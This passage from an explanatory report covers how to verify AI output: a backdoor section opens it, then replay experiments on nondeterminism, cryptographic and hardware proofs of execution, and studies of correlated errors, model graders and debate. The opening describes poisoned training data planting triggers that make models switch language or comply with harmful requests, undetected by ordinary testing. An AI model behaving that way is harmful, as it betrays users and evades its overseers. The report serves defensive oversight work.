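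In further experiments, the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. This held for a trigger that switched the model from English to German, and for one added during later training that made a model comply with harmful requests. In the language-switching test, the backdoored models behaved normally without the trigger, and even with a similar phrase in its place, so ordinary testing would probably miss the backdoor.

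The number of poisoned documents needed stayed constant in models from 600 million to 13 billion weights, but it may not stay constant at a hundred times the size. Current commercial models are much larger than the largest one tested. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed in. The experiments did not test whether the poisoned documents would have passed the filters that developers apply to the web pages they collect.

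The finding means that an isolated system can contain a backdoor even if nobody has tampered with its weights since training. If the developer unknowingly trained it on poisoned text, checking the signature on the weights will not reveal the backdoor, because the signature will be genuine.

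## Replay experiments: why the same input gives different outputs

Operators who suspect that something went wrong in a run can repeat the computation on a trusted copy of the system, which is called a reference run. A divergence is a difference between the output and what operators expected from the reference run or from experience. A difference between two runs does not necessarily point to a fault or a change in the set-up, because language models often give different answers to the same prompt. This happens even at a temperature of 0, where the program always picks the token with the highest score and uses no random numbers.

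*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, shows how much a model's answers to the same prompt can vary. The researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large model whose weights are public, and generated 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 distinct answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 of them continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both are true, but the texts later differed in other ways. When the researchers changed the arithmetic so that it no longer depended on how many requests the server processed together, all 1,000 answers were identical.

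### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store the numbers in a language model with only a few significant digits and round the result of each step. The order in which they add numbers can therefore change the total.

A computer that rounds every result to three significant digits could get different totals for 1,000 plus five 4s, depending on how it splits the work. The true total is 1,020. If one processor core adds the numbers in turn, each 4 is lost to rounding, because 1,004 rounds to 1,000, and the total stays at 1,000. If three cores take two numbers each, the first adds 1,000 and 4 and gets 1,000 after rounding, while the other two get 8 each. Adding the first 8 to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010, and adding the second gives 1,018, which rounds to 1,020. If the total is one token's score and a rival token scores 1,010, the rival wins only when one core does all the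 adding.

Real computers keep more digits, but they also add many more numbers. Thinking Machines added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

According to Thinking Machines, the software that language models normally use avoids operations in which the order that a graphics chip's cores finish affects the result. The company therefore rejects the common explanation that a model's answers vary because the chip adds its cores' results in whatever order they finish. In its test, a graphics chip repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times and gave exactly the same result every time.

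The order of addition changes with the size of the batch, which is the group of requests that a server processes together. In a large batch, there is enough work to give each core whole sums. In a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores, as in the example with three cores. The number of other requests is therefore a hidden input that affects the rounding, although nothing from other users' prompts leaks into the answer.

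Some models' outputs depend more directly on the rest of the batch. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few specialised parts of the network, called experts. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) note in *DiFR* that experts can have limited capacity, so the other requests in a batch can affect which experts process a given token.

### One request at a time

An isolated machine with one user can process requests one at a time, which keeps the batch size at one. The same prompt should then give the same answer at temperature 0, as long as the hardware, software and settings stay the same. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) used runs with a batch size of one as the reference in one experiment. They point out that this would badly slow down a server with many users, but a clinic with a single terminal would lose little speed.

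The software can also change the order of addition by the way it splits up a long prompt. Many programs store intermediate results for a piece of text and reuse them when a later prompt begins with the same text. The same prompt may therefore involve slightly different sums after a similar prompt than after a restart. Operators who need exact repeats can clear the stored results before each run or turn off reuse. They also need a reference machine with the same type of chip and the same software, because another chip may add in a different order.

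Isolation alone does not remove batch effects. If hundreds of staff share one server on a classified network, the answers they get will vary for the same reason a public chatbot's do. A difference between two runs at temperature 0 is therefore weak evidence of a fault on such a server, but on a single-user machine whose set-up should not have changed, it is strong evidence of a fault or a change to the set-up.

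### How often a token changes

Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *MarginGate*, measured how often the batch size changes a token at temperature 0. They ran a request in batches of several sizes and compared each answer with the one from a reference run whose arithmetic did not depend on the batch. They counted tokens only up to the first difference, because after that the model continues a different text.

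| Test questions | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 0.32% | 0.45% | 0.61% | 0.86% | 1.02% |
| Competition maths (MATH500) | 0.48% | 0.36% | 0.47% | 0.67% | 1.16% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 0.51% | 0.59% | 0.84% | 1.27% | 1.09% |

Small rates add up over a long answer. If each token has a 0.5 per cent chance of changing, and the tokens are independent, the chance that an answer of 500 tokens stays the same throughout is

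0.995<sup>500</sup> ≈ 0.08

About 92 per cent of such answers would differ from the reference somewhere. That share would be about 80 per cent at the lowest rate in the table, 0.32 per cent, and about 99.8 per cent at the highest, 1.27 per cent.

However, the tokens are not independent. Rounding can change a token only where the two leading scores are close, and at most positions one token is far ahead. If every token had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of changing, about 400 of Thinking Machines' 1,000 answers would have diverged within the first 102 tokens, but none did. Some prompts also lead to many more near-ties than others. If half the answers contained no near-ties and every token in the other half had a 1 per cent chance of changing, the average would still be 0.5 per cent, but about half of the 500-token answers would match the reference instead of 8 per cent.

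Gond and colleagues found that the rate of differences varied widely between prompt sources, even with a single model, Llama-3.1-8B. They processed 4,096 requests from each of several sources and counted how often the fast run differed from a repeatable check. It differed 3,351 times on scientific papers, or about once in 240 tokens, and 96 times on ordinary chatbot conversations, or about once in 8,000 tokens. On one set of artificial prompts, it never differed. Operators therefore need to measure the rate on their own prompts to judge how many differences to expect.

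### What identical answers cost

Making every sum independent of the batch slows a server. In an early test by Thinking Machines, a server took 26 seconds to write 1,000 short answers normally, 55 seconds with repeatable arithmetic, and 42 seconds after the researchers improved one part of that arithmetic. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang, a widely used program for running models, produced 24 to 36 per cent fewer tokens per second in its repeatable mode. This mode can also slow answers for users who do not need repeatability. When one of 11 simultaneous requests needed a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the slower arithmetic, and output fell from 931 tokens per second to 415.

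Their alternative, LLM-42, writes a few dozen tokens at full speed and then recomputes them in a single pass. This second pass is repeatable because it always handles the same number of tokens and so adds numbers in the same order. If the two results agree, LLM-42 releases the tokens to the user. If they differ, it keeps the tokens before the first mismatch, takes the next one from the second pass, discards the rest and continues from there. In the test with 11 requests, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second.

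Chu and colleagues' method, MarginGate, recomputes a token to check it only when the two leading candidates have close scores. With Llama-3.1-8B, MarginGate checked about 19 per cent of tokens and took 29 per cent longer than the normal method, while LLM-42 took 65 per cent longer. MarginGate saves less time when close scores are more common. With the DeepSeek model, it had to check half the tokens and was slower than LLM-42.

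The researchers report that every answer matched the reference, but they chose the threshold for a "close" score because it gave that result on the same runs. Their percentages are consistent with about 120 runs for each setting. Even if they had set the threshold before the runs, 120 matches would only support a mismatch rate below about 2.5 per cent, by the rule of three.

Repeatable arithmetic doesn't necessarily make an answer better. If two tokens are nearly tied, it only ensures that the model picks the same one every time.

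### Separating noise from a fault

Comparing two finished texts is a poor way to look for a fault, because one harmless near-tie between tokens early on can change everything after it. Karvonen and colleagues avoid this with Token-DiFR ("token divergence from reference"). The verifier gives a trusted copy of the model the prompt and the suspect answer. At each position, the copy scores the possible next tokens given the answer's preceding tokens, so a difference at one position does not disrupt the comparison at later ones. The copy can process the whole answer at once, which is often three to five times faster than generating it.

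When the temperature is above 0, the verifier also needs the random seed, the number from which the program generates its random draws. Many programs choose a token by adding a separate random number, multiplied by the temperature, to each token's score and picking the token with the largest total. If the random numbers follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, the program picks each token with exactly the probability *p<sub>i</sub>* given by the formula for the temperature. A verifier with the same seed draws the same random numbers, so its totals can differ from the original run's only if the scores do.

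If two tokens have scores of 2 and 0 at a temperature of 1, and the seed gives them random numbers of −0.4 and 1.8, their totals are 1.6 and 1.8, so a correct run picks the second token. If the answer contains the first token instead, Token-DiFR records a gap of 0.2. Rounding could easily explain this gap. In Chu and colleagues' calibration runs, the batch size changed leading scores by up to 0.5 in one model and up to 4.2 in another. A gap of 10 would suggest another cause, such as the wrong weights or seed.

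A single gap is rarely conclusive, so Token-DiFR averages the gaps over many tokens. Karvonen and colleagues tested it on three models, with about a million tokens for each set-up. Some set-ups differed only in harmless ways, such as the type of chip, and others had deliberate faults. In honest runs, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched the reference.

One of the deliberate faults was 4-bit compression, which saves memory by storing each weight with about a quarter of the usual digits. Token-DiFR distinguished the compressed models from correctly run ones with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. This AUC is the same measure as the AUROC in the Raspberry Pi study, except that Karvonen and colleagues counted only settings with at most 1 per cent false alarms. Detecting milder compression, of only the model's stored intermediate results, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. Each token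 gave little evidence of a fault, because even a faulty set-up often matched the reference on more than 95 per cent of tokens.

The method works best when the verifier uses the same type of chip and software as the system it is checking. With one model, the basic version could reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 after a few thousand tokens on matching hardware, but not on a mixture of chips. Operators of an isolated system can usually match the hardware by keeping a second machine of the same type.

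The verifier also needs a copy of the weights, so customers of a company that keeps its weights secret cannot use the method themselves. For models with public weights, customers can send test prompts at temperature 0, where sampling needs no seed, but a dishonest company could run the proper model for those prompts and a cheaper one for everything else.

Someone must still decide how large a difference is acceptable. Karvonen and colleagues ran one model with a different, reputable software package and found differences about as large as those from the milder compression. They considered these too large to count as noise and excluded the package from their main results, though another team might reasonably have accepted them.

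A difference between runs can matter to the reader even when it isn't evidence of a fault in the machine. If one run gives Feynman's birthplace as Queens and another as New York City, both are correct. But if a near-tie decides whether a summary of a patient's notes says "once daily" or "twice daily", someone should check the notes before relying on either version, even though the computer may have worked properly.

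### Comparing a run with an idealised one

Users who do not have a model's weights need evidence from someone who does. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proposes random audits in which the company running a model must prove how far its computation was from an idealised run without rounding. The experiments used 32-bit arithmetic to approximate the ideal run and 16-bit arithmetic for the honest servers.

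As in Token-DiFR, the idealised run has to follow the same tokens as the real one. At each position, the method calculates the distance between the two sets of probabilities by adding up the absolute differences and halving the total. If the real run gave two tokens probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12 and the idealised run gives 0.80 and 0.20, the distance is 0.08.

In honest runs of Llama3-70B, the distance was above 0.1 at only 0.017 per cent of positions. Compressing the model to 8-bit numbers raised this to 1.7 per cent, and replacing it with a model about a ninth of the size raised it to 11 per cent. Individual answers from the compressed model were still hard to recognise. At a threshold that should almost never flag an honest answer, the method flagged 1.3 to 10.3 per cent of these, compared with at least 42 per cent of answers from a substitute model.

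Guo and colleagues make up for this with many audits. Suppose a company cheats on 10 per cent of requests and the test detects 1 per cent of the affected answers. Each audit then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing the company, and about 3,000 audits give a 95 per cent chance of doing so. The calculation is the same as for 3,000 clean tests.

The audits are suited to catching companies that cut costs on a large scale. They would probably miss an attacker who altered one answer a month, since they check only a few answers. The estimated false alarm rate, below 1 in 100,000 answers, is also uncertain because the researchers extrapolated it from the largest distances in a sample of only a few thousand honest answers.

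### Trusted hardware

Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, a protected area that other software on the machine cannot read or alter. The processor computes a short fingerprint of the loaded program and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. A user who checks the signature has evidence that this program was running. If the program also checks the fingerprint of the weights, the evidence covers them too.

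Of the strong forms of evidence for execution integrity, this currently adds the least computing overhead. Guo and colleagues cite an overhead of about 20 per cent on Nvidia's H100 chips. They present IMMACULATE as a method that needs no trusted hardware, but their prototype computed its proofs in a protected area of an ordinary processor. Each audited request took 400 to 900 times as long there as the original answer took on graphics chips, but so few requests need an audit that this adds little overall. Normal service slowed by 1 per cent or less.

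Users have to trust the chip's manufacturer. According to Song (2026) in *FlashProve-Next*, this involves trusting the manufacturer's master keys, its firmware, and the chip's resistance to side-channel attacks, in which someone extracts secrets by measuring things such as timing or power use. Operators of an isolated machine also have to bring in the manufacturer's current lists of withdrawn keys by hand, or they may accept a signature made with a stolen key. The signature identifies the program but doesn't show that the chip computed correctly, so if a faulty chip adds two numbers wrongly, the result will still have a valid signature.

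### Proofs that a program ran

A cryptographic proof of execution lets someone check a model's output without trusting the machine that produced it. Along with the output, the machine produces a file that a simple program can use to confirm that the stated weights and prompt lead to the stated output. The mathematics resembles the exchange about the total of *g*(*x*, *y*), in which a false claim survived only if a random pick favoured it. In a zero-knowledge proof, the file reveals nothing else, so a company can prove that it used certain weights without disclosing them.

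Until recently, such proofs were too slow for large models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) found that zkLLM, a system from 2024, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion weights. Karvonen and colleagues quoted an estimate of 18 days for a 2,000-token answer from a somewhat larger model. The estimate assumed a separate proof for every token, but one proof can cover the whole text.

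*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) does this for models with about 32 billion weights. On one graphics chip, Sable produced a proof for a text of 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds, for about 6.4 cents. The proof is about 135 megabytes, and checking it takes 19 seconds on one core of an ordinary processor. Across Sable's tests, proving took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) compares a range of published systems and reports proving times of roughly 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token, based on each developer's own figures.

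Sable's proofs reveal some information about the computation (they are not zero-knowledge), and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would be enough to leak secret weights. He therefore recommends the system for models with public weights. Operators of a classified system would also have to consider what a proof might reveal about the prompt before letting it leave the building. Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights and, according to Solberg, proves about 111 tokens per second on one H100 chip for a model with 400 billion weights. However, it does not check the random choice of tokens, and it accepts an answer as valid even if somebody has cut it short.

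Both systems prove the computations of a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because rounding makes ordinary arithmetic too unpredictable for an exact proof. This version is a slightly different model. In Solberg's test with Qwen2.5-32B, its first choice of token matched the ordinary version's at only 86.3 per cent of positions. Other models he converted scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on two standard tests, so the quality may be similar even where the words differ. But a proof about the whole-number version doesn't cover the ordinary version's answers, so it benefits users only if operators serve the whole-number version.

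Song tries to prove what the ordinary model did by sampling parts of the computation and checking that each is correct to within a rounding allowance. At the default settings, a dishonest company could skip almost half of the computation, or replace almost half of the tokens, in every answer and still pass. Lowering that limit from a half to a tenth would make each proof take about 6.6 times as much work. The work is a preprint by a single researcher, and Song proved full answers only from small models.

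Users of a cryptographic proof have to trust the program that checks it, the mathematical assumptions behind it, and the published fingerprint of the weights. Anyone with a copy of the public weights can compute Sable's fingerprint and compare it with the published one. Operators who own the machine and have the weights are usually better off with a reference run, since it takes one more run instead of 40 or 50. Proofs are more useful to outsiders who cannot repeat the run, such as a court or a customer.

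### Finding the cause of a divergence

Operators can narrow down the cause by changing one thing at a time. Before restarting anything, they should save the answer, the complete prompt and the logs, and find the first token that differs from the reference run. Then they can work through six checks.

1. **Input.** Compare the two prompts token by token, including standing instructions, attached documents, earlier messages and anything the software adds, such as today's date. An exact match rules out the possibility that the two runs answered different questions.
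2. **Version.** Compare the versions of the program that runs the model, the drivers and the tool that cuts text into tokens. If they match, a software update is not the cause.
3. **Settings.** Compare the temperature, the random seed, the limits on which tokens the program may pick, the maximum length and the number formats. This rules out intended randomness and a compression setting that somebody has switched on by mistake.
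4. **Batch.** Clear the stored intermediate results and run the prompt alone on both machines. If the answers now agree, the batch or the stored results probably caused the difference. A small gap between the leading scores at the first differing token supports this explanation, while a large gap counts against it.
5. **Hardware.** Run the prompt on a third machine of the same type. If it agrees with the reference, suspicion falls on the original machine, which may have a faulty chip or faulty memory. If both disagree with the reference, the trusted copy may be the one at fault.
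6. **Weights.** Compute the fingerprint of the weights on each machine, compare it with the publisher's signed one, and load the weights again. This rules out the wrong file, a damaged copy, and tampering after the publisher signed the file.

Comparing fingerprints of the weights is quick, so staff who suspect tampering should do that first. The first three checks also depend on good records. If nobody saved the seed or the full prompt, the operators may never be able to explain why the outputs differ.

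Some faults are intermittent, so a single repeat can miss them. If a memory fault affects one run in 1,000, one repeat will probably look normal, and it would take about 3,000 clean repeats to support a rate below that. If a large difference remains unexplained after all six checks, the safest course is to stop using the machine for important work until somebody finds the cause.

### What an exact repeat cannot reveal

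An exact repeat is evidence of execution integrity, but the trusted copy has the same training, prompt and documents as the original. It will therefore repeat any error that comes from them, such as an outdated cement price, and contain any backdoor that poisoned training text put in the original. Using Thinking Machines' repeatable arithmetic, a model produced 1,000 identical accounts of Feynman's life. If it had learned the wrong birthplace, all 1,000 could have contained that mistake.

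## Experiments on agreement between independent systems

A trusted copy of a model repeats the model's mistakes, so operators who want a second opinion have to ask a different system. They can keep each system from seeing the other's answer. The value of a matching answer then depends on how often both systems are wrong on the same questions.

Suppose each of two systems errs on a share *p* of questions. If the errors are independent, both systems err on *p*² of them. If the errors have a correlation of *ρ*, where 0 means they coincide no more often than chance and 1 means they always coincide, both err on

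*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

If two systems each err on a fraction *p* of questions, the correlation between their errors is the excess of joint errors over *p*², divided by *p*(1 − *p*), the largest excess possible. When *p* is 1 per cent, independent systems both err on 0.01 per cent of questions. A correlation of 0.3 raises this to about 0.31 per cent, some thirty times as many. For the same correlation, this ratio grows as the systems become more accurate. If each errs on only 0.1 per cent of questions, joint errors are about 300 times as common as independence predicts.

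### Twenty-seven programs for one job

Engineers relied on independence long before language models. N-version programming takes a majority vote among programs written separately from one specification. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether such programs fail independently.

Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs without discussing the work with each other. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile. Once a program had passed 200 random tests, the researchers ran it on a million more inputs and compared its results with those of a 28th, heavily tested program.

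Six of the programs never failed, the average failure rate was 0.07 per cent, and the worst program failed on just under 1 per cent of inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 of the million inputs. They failed together on 1,255, including two inputs on which eight programs failed. One program from Virginia failed 2,297 times and one from California 936 times, so if their failures had been independent, they would have shared about two. They shared 325, even though the correlation between their failures was only about 0.22.

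Several students made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. Others remembered that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 0 degrees, but forgot that they also do at 180 degrees. Programs with different mistakes could also fail together, because some inputs were hard for everyone to handle correctly. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) modelled how this happens in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*.

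Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of the method, and three of his former students objected to Knight and Leveson's experiment. They said that the programmers were students working casually, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that the task was too small to allow much variety. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson quote these objections and answer that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments, wherever the critics had published failure rates, and that the critics had never tested for independence. A NASA project, whose team included one of the critics, John Kelly, then ran 20 other programs on 921,000 inputs and, according to the reply, also found that failures were not independent.

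Mark Joseph objected that a voting system gives a wrong result only if the failed programs produce similar wrong outputs. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no result has also failed. That is true of a missile interceptor, but Joseph's objection matters more for users of AI, because a person comparing three answers gets a useful warning if all three differ.

Voting did improve reliability. Groups of three programs failed on about 0.004 per cent of inputs on average, roughly one seventeenth of the rate for single programs. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been about 0.0001 per cent. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that people are trying the method again, now that language models have made extra versions easy to produce.

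### Shared errors in language models

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used answers from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models pick the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. On HELM, with 71 models, this happened 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if the models had chosen among the wrong options at random. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, it happened 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent at random.

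Having the same developer raised this agreement by about 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on Hugging Face. A shared architecture, the basic design of the network, added about 8 points on Hugging Face. Accuracy had a large effect on HELM. The study's regression predicts that two models from different companies would give the same wrong answer to about 60 per cent of the questions both got wrong if their accuracy was average, and to about 74 per cent if it was one standard deviation above average. On Hugging Face the same increase in accuracy adds only about 5 points. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

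The effect of shared training data is harder to establish because models with the same developer or architecture often also share training data, and these comparisons do not separate its effect from those of developer and architecture.

Random choice is also a weak baseline, since almost everyone finds some wrong options plausible. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for this by checking how often other models chose the same wrong answer. On their scale, 0 means a pair shares no more wrong answers than this would predict, and 1 is the maximum. Pairs whose texts had the most patterns in common, as measured with file-compression software, scored about 0.17, and those with the fewest scored about 0.09. Picking models whose answers differed in meaning made almost no difference.

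Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked more recent models to choose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from different companies, each chose correctly 91 to 93 per cent of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

Mistakes in the reference labels could explain part of that correlation. Suppose 4 per cent of the labels are wrong and each judge errs independently on 4 per cent of pairs. Judges that answer correctly will be marked wrong together on the mislabelled pairs, and the measured correlation will be about 0.46 even though their real errors are independent. Hossain and colleagues found that the correlation barely changed when they adjusted for the difficulty of each pair, but they do not claim to have identified its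 cause.

The dependence can be even stronger when models give numbers. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models for rough estimates of unknown quantities. The correlation between errors was 0.91 for two answers from the same model and 0.59 for answers from different models. After the statistical adjustment for families of similar test questions, thirty estimates from one model count as about 1.1 independent estimates, and thirty from different models count as about 1.65.

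*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions. That figure exaggerates how far the models share faults, because an unlikely event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. But such events probably don't explain all of the correlation, since the paper puts the usual figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3.

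### Sampling one model many times

The easiest way to get several answers is to ask one model the same question repeatedly at a temperature above 0. Choosing the most common of these answers is known as self-consistency. In an early test, doing this with 40 samples raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM on school maths from 56.5 to 74.4 per cent, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

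Voting helps when the model gives the right answer more often than any other, even if that is less than half the time. Otherwise, more samples make a wrong answer more likely to win. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) studies tests that contain both kinds of question. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions, and is right 80 per cent of the time on half of them and 40 per cent on the rest. A single answer is right 60 per cent of the time. A vote of three raises this to 62.4 per cent and a vote of five to 63.0, but with more votes accuracy falls towards 50 per cent, because the majority answer approaches always being right on the easy questions and always being wrong on the hard ones.

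*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested two small models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. A vote of 64 samples was less likely to be right than a single sample on 57 per cent of the problems for one model and 66 per cent for the other. These percentages do not show how much overall accuracy changed, because they leave out how much the vote changed the chance of a correct answer on each problem.

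Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested how this affects voting, using Qwen3 models, which can run with or without reasoning on the same weights. In all ten comparisons, reasoning made two wrong answers to a problem more likely to match. With the 32-billion-weight model on competition maths, the chance rose from 30 to 49 per cent.

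Reasoning also made the models wrong less often, which roughly cancelled the effect on voting. Across eight models on the same maths set, taking eight samples instead of one removed about a quarter of the errors, with or without reasoning. On four other sets, it removed 16 per cent of errors for reasoning models and 9 per cent for the others. Althoubi also tried giving more weight to answers that seemed more confident, but none of the 280 combinations of method, model and test reliably beat a plain vote.

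Even unanimous agreement can be poor confirmation that an answer is correct, especially on harder questions. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), all eight candidate answers agreed on 59 per cent of the questions in MedQA, a medical exam set, and 13 per cent of the unanimous answers were wrong. On the harder MedXpertQA, 79 per cent of the unanimous answers were wrong.

### Asking different models

Different models are less likely to agree on the same wrong answer than repeated attempts by one model, which makes the right answer easier to pick out. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had one model produce 12 candidate answers to each problem, then selected either the most common answer or the one chosen by a vote of four models from different companies, each of which had solved the problem separately. The mixed panel raised accuracy from 65.4 to 72.6 per cent on 674 olympiad problems. On the 30 problems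 of a 2024 American maths competition, accuracy rose from 36.7 to 56.7 per cent, a gain of six problems.

On GPQA the gain was only 2.6 points, which could be chance. All the methods Liu compared scored between 26 and 36 per cent on that test, where guessing among four options would score 25, so the set-up may have handicapped the models. The panel never agreed unanimously on a wrong answer in 60 competition problems, which suggests a rate below about 5 per cent for similar problems, by the rule of three. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, the panel agreed unanimously on a wrong answer for 14 per cent of questions.

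A vote among models is often more accurate than the average member but less accurate than the best one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice legal questions. Their majority vote was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but when models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

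Operators who have reference answers can use them to learn which model to trust on which kind of question. Kallem (2026), in *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, trained a program to choose among the answers of three models. The program beat the best single model by 4.6 percentage points and a majority vote by 8.1, though only on small subsets of four benchmarks.

### Using one model to mark another

A marking model often has no answer key, so it relies on what it knows and accepts any mistake it would have made itself. If a model gets 30 of 100 questions wrong and the marker shares 10 of those mistakes, the marker could report an accuracy of 80 per cent instead of 70. Kim and colleagues found this pattern on HELM, where markers overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company. The markers also understated the accuracy of stronger models by marking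 correct answers wrong.

Goel and colleagues had nine AI models grade other models' answers to questions from MMLU-Pro. One grader, Qwen2.5-72B, marked as correct 71 per cent of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, which has an answer key, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41 per cent and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51 per cent. All nine graders gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy.

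A model benefits least from marking its own work. In Liu's experiment, a model that scored its candidate answers and picked the best got 26.3 per cent on GPQA, compared with 33.3 per cent for taking its most common answer.

Hossain and colleagues tested panels of markers on RewardBench, which covers several kinds of task, and on PKU-SafeRLHF, which concerns safety. The markers chose between two responses, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

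| Panel | RewardBench: average marker | RewardBench: vote | Safety set: average marker | Safety set: vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 70.5% | 65% | 69.0% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 88.2% | 65% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 93.3% | 71% | 68.0% |
| All of these models | 78% | 91.5% | 67% | 71.3% |

On the safety set, the vote of GPT, Claude and Grok was less accurate than the three models' average accuracy, so their agreement would have raised confidence in the decisions without improving them. Adding weaker models that made different errors improved the vote on this set but not on RewardBench.

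A panel can also make a comparison between two systems look more certain than it is. Hossain and colleagues had ten markers judge sets of 100 response pairs. They found a statistically significant difference in 79 per cent of the sets when they counted each set's 1,000 votes as separate evidence, but in only 52 per cent when they counted each pair once.

If a marker can overrule an answer, operators should count its corrections and its new mistakes separately, as *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) recommends. A marker that corrects 30 wrong answers in 1,000 and changes 20 right answers to wrong ones raises accuracy by one percentage point, but a hospital might not accept the 20 new mistakes.

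### Debate before a weaker judge

In debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge who knows less than they do picks the winner. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018, partly by analogy with interactive proofs. They hoped that a false argument would be harder to defend than to expose, so a judge could reach correct answers that were too hard to find alone.

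The best-known experiments used questions about a story that the debaters could read and the judge could not. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues used people as both debaters and judges. Judges were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate and 74 per cent after talking to a single adviser, who might be arguing for the wrong answer. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters. Model judges were right 76 per cent of the time and human judges 88 per cent, compared with 48 and 60 per cent for judges who had only the question. The debaters could quote the story, and software confirmed which quotations were genuine, so the judges had some evidence they could use without trusting either side.

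Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried a wider range of tasks in 2024. Debate beat a single adviser who was assigned the right or wrong answer at random. It beat a judge working alone when the debaters had a text the judge lacked, but results were mixed when everyone had the same information, as in maths tasks. The models in these experiments were much weaker than those of 2026, so the percentages may not apply to current systems. The usual format also guarantees that one debater defends the right answer. Without that guarantee, two models that share a misconception may both propose wrong answers, leaving the judge no right one to choose.

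Argument without new evidence may achieve little. *Unanimously Wrong* reports a test in which models played devil's advocate against 746 answers on which all the candidates had agreed, and none of the answers changed. When the models received retrieved documents containing counter-evidence, they changed 14 to 26.5 per cent of the wrong answers and 3.3 to 5.5 per cent of the right ones. The models were reconsidering their own answers, with no separate judge, but the results suggest that an isolated system needs relevant documents more than a second round of argument.

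### What a match is worth

When two systems disagree on a question with one right answer, at least one is wrong, and both may be. To find out which, operators first have to rule out differences of wording or detail, such as "Queens" and "New York City", and then check the answers against something other than another model.

Agreement between two models is weaker evidence that an answer is right when their errors are correlated. Suppose each model gets 10 per cent of questions wrong and, when both are wrong, they give the same answer 60 per cent of the time. If their errors were independent, only about 0.7 per cent of their matching answers would be wrong. With a correlation of 0.5, the figure is 3.7 per cent. Matching answers are then still right 96.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for one model alone. Comparing the two models exposes about two thirds of each model's errors,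 but the other third will appear to be confirmed because both models give the same wrong answer.

Two models can also agree because operators gave both the same outdated price list. Models that give the same answer may have different reasons for it. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), pairs of clinical models gave the same answer 81 per cent of the time, but on average 9 per cent of the medical concepts that either model cited appeared in both explanations.

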